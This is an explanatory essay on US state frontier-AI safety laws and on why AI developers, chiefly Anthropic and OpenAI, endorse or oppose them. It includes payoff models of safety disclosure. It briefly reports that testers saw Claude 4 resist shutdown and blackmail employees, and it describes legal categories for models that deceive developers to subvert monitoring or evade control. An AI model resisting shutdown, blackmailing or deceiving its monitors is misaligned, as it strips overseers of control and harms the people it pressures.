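# Why AI developers endorse or oppose safety legislation

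## The safety laws at issue and how companies take positions on them

Since 2024, US legislatures have debated laws meant to reduce the risk that a highly capable AI model contributes to a catastrophe, and three states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted one. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Six of them matter most to the debate: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, Microsoft and Meta, for which AI models are one business among several; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Some of these companies endorsed bills that others opposed, and some changed position from one bill to the next.

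Much of the disagreement concerns particular provisions. A company that accepts a duty to publish its safety procedures may well oppose a duty to let an outsider check them, and journalists tend to describe both stances as positions on "AI regulation".

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

The laws grew out of voluntary commitments that AI companies made in 2023 and 2024. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have their models tested inside and outside the company before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, this time including xAI, made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for severe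 risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do to stay below that level. Neither set of commitments carried a penalty, so a company that published something vague or stopped complying risked little more than embarrassment.

A transparency mandate turns promises of this kind into legal duties but leaves most of their content to the company. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The statute doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be, but it requires a large developer to write and publish a framework, comply with it, and make no materially false statements about its compliance. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that violates any of these requirements.

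Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic explained its endorsement by writing that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". The word "quietly" is accurate, because a developer may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer may also choose what goes into the enforceable document. Anthropic now keeps both a Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and similar rules, and its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary and which may go further than the law. SB 53 does not oblige the company to keep a promise that appears only in the older policy, although a misleading public statement about that promise could still break the law.

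### California's SB 53, step by step

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It is the narrower successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

The law covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of computing). Later fine-tuning of the model counts towards the total. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but that analysts project about 30 by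 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The law will therefore cover more companies each year unless the legislature changes that threshold, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend annually whether to do so.

**What counts as a catastrophe.** The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, as well as losses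 from a fall in a company's share price. It does not cover everyday harms such as bias, small-scale fraud or damage to a user's mental health.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its security for unreleased weights, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models that it uses only internally, such as the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year. The verb "approaches" gives developers a lot of discretion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis members had at the final hearing, explains that the bill sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic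 risk. On that reading, a developer could write that it uses no outside assessors and still satisfy that item.

**Reports at release.** When a frontier developer of any size releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The system cards that companies already publish with their models can serve as the report. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

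**Incident reporting.** A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count as incidents only if they result in death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

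**Whistleblowers.** The law forbids frontier developers to silence or punish employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. It protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers disclosures to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

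Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek them. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a company above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold has reporting duties with no fine attached.

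Secondary accounts often give a different figure. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, for example, puts the maximum penalty at US$10 million for repeated violations. That figure comes from an earlier draft, not the enacted text. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Anyone comparing companies' statements about SB 53 therefore has to check which version each statement refers to.

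### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. She objected in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The rewritten law, which she signed in March 2026, follows SB 53 closely and uses the same $500 million threshold. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30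 million. Earlier drafts included third-party audits and whistleblower protections, but the final version has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

New York still went further than California in a few respects. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the listed risks, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. The New York act also creates a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, and includes rulemaking authority, whereas California's emergency office can make rules only to recognise equivalent federal reporting standards.

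Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the law's main novelty as an annual independent audit, the first any state has required of frontier developers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
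| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
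| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one; also $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, of compliance |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frameworks and transparency reports. Law firms and newspapers usually call this a "safety audit", which overstates it, because the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the model is dangerous. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass. The auditor must have access to unredacted material and experience with people who understand frontier model safety, and may hold no financial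 interest in the developer. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. None of the three states requires an independent evaluation, in which outsiders test the model itself and its safeguards.

As of October 2026, only California's law is binding. The Illinois rules on whistleblowers and disclosure statements (filings that list a developer's owners and contact persons) begin in January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the framework and audit obligations begin a year later.

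The three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so they matter well beyond state borders. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The European Union has its own Code of Practice for the same companies.

### The forms a position can take, and what each leaves behind

**Endorsement** is the plainest way to take a position and the easiest to verify. In California, organisations register their positions with the committee hearing a bill, which prints the list, often with extracts from their letters. Anthropic's letter in support of SB 53 is preserved this way. In Illinois, people and organisations can file witness slips, which are short online forms, before a hearing, and can also give written or oral testimony. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing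 Details* shows this system in use. An endorsement made before the vote is better evidence of support than praise after the signing, when a company loses nothing by praising the law.

**"Support if amended"** makes support conditional on a list of changes. Anthropic took this position on SB 1047 in July 2024. **"Oppose unless amended"** sounds harsher, but an organisation with much the same list can choose it. On SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet registered as opposed unless amended, and asked among other things for a 60-day right to correct violations before penalties. Organisations taking either position write a letter, which is more informative than the label. The labels also go out of date quickly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not have had time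 to revise their positions after amendments published only the week before.

Companies also put outright opposition in writing. During the SB 1047 fight in August 2024, Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers lengthy letters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that the letters contained little about the bill's whistleblower protections, and Google declined to comment when asked about those protections. A company's opposition to a bill is therefore weak evidence about its view of any one provision.

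**Neutrality** is easy to confuse with **silence**. A neutral company has said that it takes no side, sometimes because negotiators met its main demands. A company that has said nothing, and so is absent from lists of supporters and opponents, may be indifferent, divided internally, or inclined to work through others.

In **opposition through a trade association**, a company works through a body that lobbies on behalf of many members. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testified for one such association, NetChoice, on 26 May 2026 that the audit requirement "creates an impossible compliance obligation". The testimony is public and carries NetChoice's name, but it does not show which members asked for it or whether any of them disagreed, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the position of each member.

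The hardest form to document is **private lobbying that differs from the public statement**. Lobbying disclosures, where the law requires them, typically show how much a company spent and which bills or subjects its lobbyists worked on, but generally not which side they took or which clause they wanted removed. Sometimes the only visible trace is the change in the bill's text. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the scaling back of the RAISE Act to pressure from the technology industry. The text shows that penalties were cut, but not who asked for the cut. Lobbying can also push a bill forward. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that, at the urging of industry lobbyists, Illinois lawmakers modelled SB 315 on the other states' laws in pursuit of a "de facto" national standard.

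### Positions on SB 53 and SB 315

Companies' positions can change quickly, as they did in Illinois. In April 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) described the two companies as backing opposing bills on liability for AI catastrophes. By late May, both publicly supported SB 315, including its audit requirement. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply to requests for comment, according to a news report from the day the House passed the bill, carried in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. The Daily Herald, covering the signing in July, also names OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters during the bill's passage.

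The best single source for companies' positions on SB 53 is the committee's list dated 11 September 2025. Anthropic is the only one of the six companies on it. In the table, "Not registered" means the company had not formally taken a side with the committee by that date, though it may have stated a position elsewhere or later.

| Company | Bill | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorsed; registered in support | 11 September 2025 |
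| OpenAI | SB 53 | Not registered for or against | 11 September 2025 |
| Google | SB 53 | Not registered for or against | 11 September 2025 |
| Microsoft | SB 53 | Not registered for or against | 11 September 2025 |
| Meta | SB 53 | Not registered for or against | 11 September 2025 |
| xAI | SB 53 | Not registered for or against | 11 September 2025 |
| Anthropic | SB 315 | Publicly supported | May 2026 |
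| OpenAI | SB 315 | Publicly supported | May 2026 |
| Google | SB 315 | No public position found; no immediate reply to the press | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | SB 315 | No public position found | May 2026 |
| Meta | SB 315 | No public position found; no immediate reply to the press | May 2026 |
| xAI | SB 315 | No public position found; no immediate reply to the press | May 2026 |

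## The case for endorsing binding rules: Anthropic

Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53. It announced its endorsement on 8 September 2025, in the last week of the legislative session (Anthropic, 2025). At the time, large business and technology groups still opposed the bill, and it was unclear whether Newsom would sign it.

Anthropic conceded that it would prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state laws. But Congress had not passed one by September 2025, and the company wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The choice at the time was therefore between a state law and no law.

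Anthropic also argued that the bill required little that was new. The company already published its Responsible Scaling Policy and detailed system cards, and it said that Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. A company that already does these things would have to change little to comply, but it would no longer be free to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that Anthropic had kept up its safety testing while being profitable and growing fast, so the other large companies could do the same. He also mentioned unflattering results from such testing, in which researchers had seen Claude 4 resist being shut down and blackmail employees.

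The bill exempted startups and smaller companies from its heavier duties, which Anthropic supported because they are less likely to build dangerous models. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic also supported the exemption because it did not want to hold back competitors, or even be "accused of stifling competition". He evidently knew that people would suspect a large company of supporting regulation to hurt small ones, a charge that is the subject of a body of literature.

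He was less enthusiastic about SB 1047, the 2024 bill on which Anthropic had sought amendments. He told KQED that the company "had mixed feelings about it". He thought the bill had a good idea at its heart but would have made companies comply with precise tests that were too rigid for a fast-moving field and would soon be out of date. After vetoing the bill, Newsom convened a working group of academics and industry experts, which recommended an approach of "trust but verify". SB 53 follows that approach by requiring disclosure and leaving the choice of tests to the developer. The argument against writing precise tests into law is a serious one, because when Anthropic wrote its own safety policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and a test designed for them would have missed most of what matters about models that run code and use computers by themselves.

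The drawback of this flexibility is that a law that prescribes no test can't penalise a company for choosing a poor one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but still wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. It also warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models.

### The competition argument as a game

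In its endorsement, Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, competition could give companies "growing incentives" to cut back their safety work and disclosures as their models became more powerful. We can model this reasoning as a game in which two developers, A and B, each decide whether to publish or withhold their safety findings. The numbers are illustrative units of benefit to each company.

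| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A company that publishes alone is at a disadvantage because publishing takes staff time, gives rivals hints and may frighten customers, while a competitor that publishes nothing looks safer than it is. When both publish, neither has that disadvantage, and customers and governments have more reason to trust the industry.

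If B publishes, A gets 3 by publishing and 4 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 1 by publishing and 2 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1 in either case, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do, and B is in the same position. Both withhold and each gets 2, although each could have had 3 if both had published. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to publish doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

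A law could impose a penalty *p* on any company that withholds. A company that withholds then gets 4 − *p* if its rival publishes and 2 − *p* if its rival withholds. Publishing gets it 3 and 1 in the same two cases, so publishing is the better choice in both if *p* > 1. Both companies then publish and neither is penalised, so each gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get without the law. A company can therefore sincerely ask to be regulated without being altruistic, which is the strongest point in Anthropic's favour.

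A company's choice depends on the expected penalty, so if a company that withholds has only a one in four chance of paying, the fine must exceed 4 to have the same effect. SB 53's maximum fine is small next to the revenue of any company that could incur it, so the law can change the choice only if a lawsuit from the Attorney General would also damage the company's reputation, drive away customers or take up managers' time. A lawsuit probably would, but nobody knows how large these effects would be.

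The payoffs are open to doubt. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. They did so before any American law required it, which is odd if withholding is always the better choice. Perhaps customers, recruits and governments reward openness. If the payoff for publishing alone were 2.5 instead of 1, and the payoff for withholding alone were 2.5 instead of 4, publishing would be the best choice even without a law. Amodei's remark that Anthropic tests its models and still makes money also casts doubt on the payoffs. But Anthropic's claim was about *growing* incentives. It forecast that companies would be more tempted to stay silent as models became more dangerous and the findings more awkward, and its endorsement named no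 company that had already cut back on disclosure.

The game also has only one round, while real companies release models several times a year and can respond to each other. Suppose each company publishes until the other withholds, then withholds permanently. Publishing is worth 3 in every round, while withholding is worth 4 once and 2 in every later round. If a company values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, publishing is at least as good as withholding when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), or *d* ≥ 1/2. Reasonably patient companies could therefore sustain disclosure on their own. This arrangement is fragile in AI because outsiders can't easily notice when a company leaves out a test result, and a company that expects the race to be settled in the next year or two won't care much about later rounds.

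A developer can satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing a vague framework, so developers can still compete by disclosing as little as possible. Anthropic has asked for more detailed disclosure to try to close that gap. The penalty also has to apply to every serious competitor, because a rival outside the law's reach still gains by staying silent.

### The promise to pause

Less than six months after the endorsement, Anthropic itself supplied the missing example of a safety promise that gave way.

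From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted largely of conditional promises. If a model crossed a certain capability level, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. The company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

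Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason as a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while the others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The careful developer is in the same position as the company in the table above that publishes alone and gets 1, with safeguards in place of disclosure.

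The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights from theft by the most capable attackers, including states, moved from Anthropic's own plans to the industry recommendations. The existing safeguards stayed in place. The company also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals it describes as public but not binding. Every three to six months, it will produce a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains its decisions to proceed.

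Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. The second commitment is a claim that Anthropic would behave well if it could be sure of the others, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a company gains by defecting even when its rival behaves well. For a company with the preferences Anthropic claims, a law is useful mainly because it gives each developer grounds to believe that the rest are complying.

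Competition was only part of the explanation. In a post accompanying the new policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, for instance, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of the later safeguards, citing a judgement by the research organisation RAND that the highest security standard was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could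 trigger a very expensive response. A pledge like this could have failed even without competitors, because nobody could agree on when it applied.

Others criticized the change. In the AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety treated it as part of a trend in which companies weaken their commitments "as profit incentives grow". On the forum LessWrong, some replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change a broken promise. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company against future temptation. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. The most damaging objection was that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change its commitment whenever it likes.

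Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in that discussion that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, and that he had written about escape clauses from early on. In his own Effective Altruism Forum post, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he asks readers to judge the changes on their merits and not presume that change is bad in itself. He has a point about the escape clauses. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to any case where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct people who thought the pledge was firm. Williams and Freund still ended up with a fairly positive view of the rewrite, because they preferred honesty about the constraints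 to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

Anthropic and its critics disagree more about whether the company is to blame than about how its voluntary promise weakened. Competition changes what a company stands to gain or lose, and much of that is profit, so it is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic acted under pressure from rivals or for the money. On either account, the promise weakened as keeping it looked likely to become expensive, which is a reason to prefer law.

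The episode is an imperfect test, though. The policy says the situation it describes, in which one developer pauses and others don't, "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of pressure. The pledge also imposed a burdensome duty to stop, and less burdensome voluntary promises seem to have held up well enough. The same rewrite *increased* what Anthropic discloses, and the company had voluntarily put an earlier set of safeguards in place in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost.

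This is awkward for the argument for SB 53 in particular, because the law mostly binds developers to promises that are easy to keep. It wouldn't have preserved Anthropic's pledge to pause, because it lets a developer weaken its framework openly, which is roughly what Anthropic did with its voluntary policy. If the problem lies with burdensome safeguards, only a stronger law addresses it. Williams and Freund drew this conclusion in early 2026, writing that by its own logic Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had. According to Anthropic's (2026) revision log, the company has since added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still contained the collective action argument.

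### The Advanced AI Framework

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a stronger law in its Advanced AI Framework, which it addressed mainly to the US federal government (Anthropic, 2026). In a summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company recalls that it supported the state transparency laws but argues that AI is progressing so fast that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient". Its main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. In an essay published the same day and quoted by Quartz, Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but subject to binding safety rules because they can cause mass harm.

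Anthropic's proposal would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a rich company that has not yet sold much. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta as meeting these conditions. Since dangerous models may become cheaper to train, Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, and it wants an agency to review the criteria every year.

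The framework is narrower than California's SB 53 in one respect. It would exempt a developer that exceeds its computing threshold but falls below both of its financial thresholds. SB 53 requires such a developer to publish transparency reports and report incidents if its models exceed California's computing threshold.

Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development. The last is included because AI that speeds up research, including research on AI itself, could make the other three arrive sooner or become more severe. SB 53 has no such category, but it does name chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic leaves off its list of priorities.

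Besides a safety framework and system cards, each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would cover all the models the company offers to the public and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. For each of the four risks, it would describe what the models can do, how someone could use them to cause harm, what safeguards exist, and how much risk remains. Anthropic adds a demanding standard for redactions, under which a reader of the public version should be able to reach a conclusion about the overall risk similar to that of someone with access to everything. Each developer would also name the officer responsible for its safety framework and certify each year that it had complied.

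**Independent evaluators.** Within six months of the law's enactment, developers would have to begin regularly engaging at least one outside evaluator. This evaluator would judge the danger, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and question the company. It would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions, and the company could withhold only confidential details. Anthropic's own policy required less at the time. It made full external review compulsory only for a significantly redacted report on a model capable of roughly doubling the pace of AI progress. The company said in February that its models had not reached that level.

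Anthropic acknowledges that a mature profession of evaluators doesn't exist yet, and it expects companies to shop around for the most lenient evaluator. Its suggested remedies include licences, public ratings, funding pooled across the industry, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases. Ideally, it says, a government agency would be able to do the evaluations itself.

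Under the framework, fines would grow with a company's global annual revenue and with repeated violations. This matters in the disclosure game because the gain from withholding presumably grows with the size of the market. A fixed cap like SB 53's becomes less of a deterrent as a company grows. The framework also calls for security programmes that protect model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders, and for protection of whistleblowers, including contractors, whom the final amendments to SB 53 left out.

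**Stopping a model.** Anthropic is firm that governments need some way "to block or deter deployment" of models that pose a significant catastrophic risk. It is much less firm about the method, and it offers a set of options that legislators could combine. In the main one, an agency reviews the published reports and may act if it finds one of four violations:

- The developer did not complete or publish the required documents.
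- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Unlike a new medicine, a model would not need approval before release, and the agency would step in afterwards if the reports revealed a problem. "Deter" is also a weaker word than "block", and a legislature could choose fines alone and still claim to be following part of the menu.

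Anthropic pairs these powers with limits on the agency. One option would make the agency sue and let a court decide, with fast or provisional measures where catastrophe is imminent. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. A third would require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a quick route to judicial review. These limits address a reasonable fear that an official who can halt a company's main product could use that power to punish a political enemy or help a friend.

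The ban on independent judgement would prevent an agency from stopping a model merely because its own experts thought it dangerous. If the developer and a properly qualified evaluator both said that the risk was acceptable, the agency would have no ground to act, however wrong they were. The scheme would then depend almost entirely on the honesty and skill of evaluators, whom the companies would choose unless an agency assigned them. Anthropic's measures against shopping around for evaluators are therefore essential, but most of them are only suggestions in the framework.

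The second half of the document recommends that governments prepare for attacks that get through anyway, for example by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, stockpiling respirators, and paying to repair the old software that infrastructure depends on. This is partly an admission that the rules in the first half, which apply to a handful of developers, can't control a dangerous capability that spreads beyond them.

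**When federal law may replace state law.** Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law should replace state law only on the functions Congress has chosen to take over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting duties. States would keep their powers over matters such as child safety and consumer protection, courts would resolve ambiguities in the states' favour, and complying with the federal rules would not make a company immune from lawsuits under state law. The Next Web links the framework's timing to negotiations in Congress over a deal that would have blocked state AI laws in return for online safety legislation.

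The condition protects states less than it first appears to, because Anthropic compares federal law with its own framework, not with the strictest state law. The framework gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does, but New York had already set a 72-hour deadline. A federal law that copied the framework would meet Anthropic's test, and it could replace New York's deadline with one five times as long.

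## The case for one national standard modelled on state laws: OpenAI

OpenAI has argued throughout the debate that the United States needs a single national standard for frontier AI, but its position on state safety laws has changed. In 2025 it treated them as an obstacle to that standard. By mid-2026 it was campaigning for them as the most realistic way to get one, and that August it asked California to add duties to a law it had earlier sought an exemption from.

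### The letter to Newsom

OpenAI first sought federal preemption of state AI laws. In a 2025 submission to the White House, it offered to share data voluntarily with the federal government in exchange, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*. It cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. By August a proposed moratorium on state AI laws had failed, at least for the time being, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported, and SB 53 was still moving through the California legislature.

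On 11 August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Governor Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced models. OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, because it had announced the week before that it would sign the Code and had already committed to working with CAISI.

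Lehane argued that the requirements California was considering would mostly duplicate those already in the EU Code. He said federal agencies could also test models using sensitive information and national security expertise that no state has. He added that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey California's law and would benefit if it slowed their American competitors. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" and asked the state to exempt small developers, because "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The argument about small developers applies poorly to SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

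Lehane did not mention SB 53, but his proposal would have made most of it optional for OpenAI. A company would have qualified by signing the EU Code or an agreement with CAISI, whether or not it then did what it had agreed to do. If a developer signed the EU Code and neglected it, California's Attorney General would have had no case, and enforcement would have been left to European regulators. An agreement with CAISI would have been an even weaker substitute for SB 53, because such agreements are voluntary, concern tests for capabilities that matter to national security, and need not require a company to publish a safety framework or report incidents to California.

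The letter still contains the reasonable idea that a company shouldn't have to write a detailed incident report for one government and then a different one for another. SB 53 includes a narrow version of this idea. It provides for recognising federal reporting standards, but only if their requirements are equivalent.

OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that this support came after Newsom signed the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode who worked on the bill, called OpenAI's description of its record "a little funny". OpenAI had sought an exemption but never registered formal opposition with the committee, so neither "supported" nor "opposed" describes its position precisely.

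### Reverse federalism

By spring 2026 Lehane had a different strategy, which he called "reverse federalism". States would pass matching safety laws, these would become a national standard in practice, and Congress would eventually adopt them. In May he told Politico (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*) that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. If Congress didn't act, OpenAI's best remaining option was to get the states to copy one another's laws.

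Companies save money when states copy one another's laws. Suppose a company spends 10 units building a compliance programme for each distinct law, and 1 unit on filings in each state. It pays 10 + *n* if *n* states pass the same law, and 11*n* if they all pass different ones. With three states the totals are 13 and 33, and with twenty they are 30 and 220.

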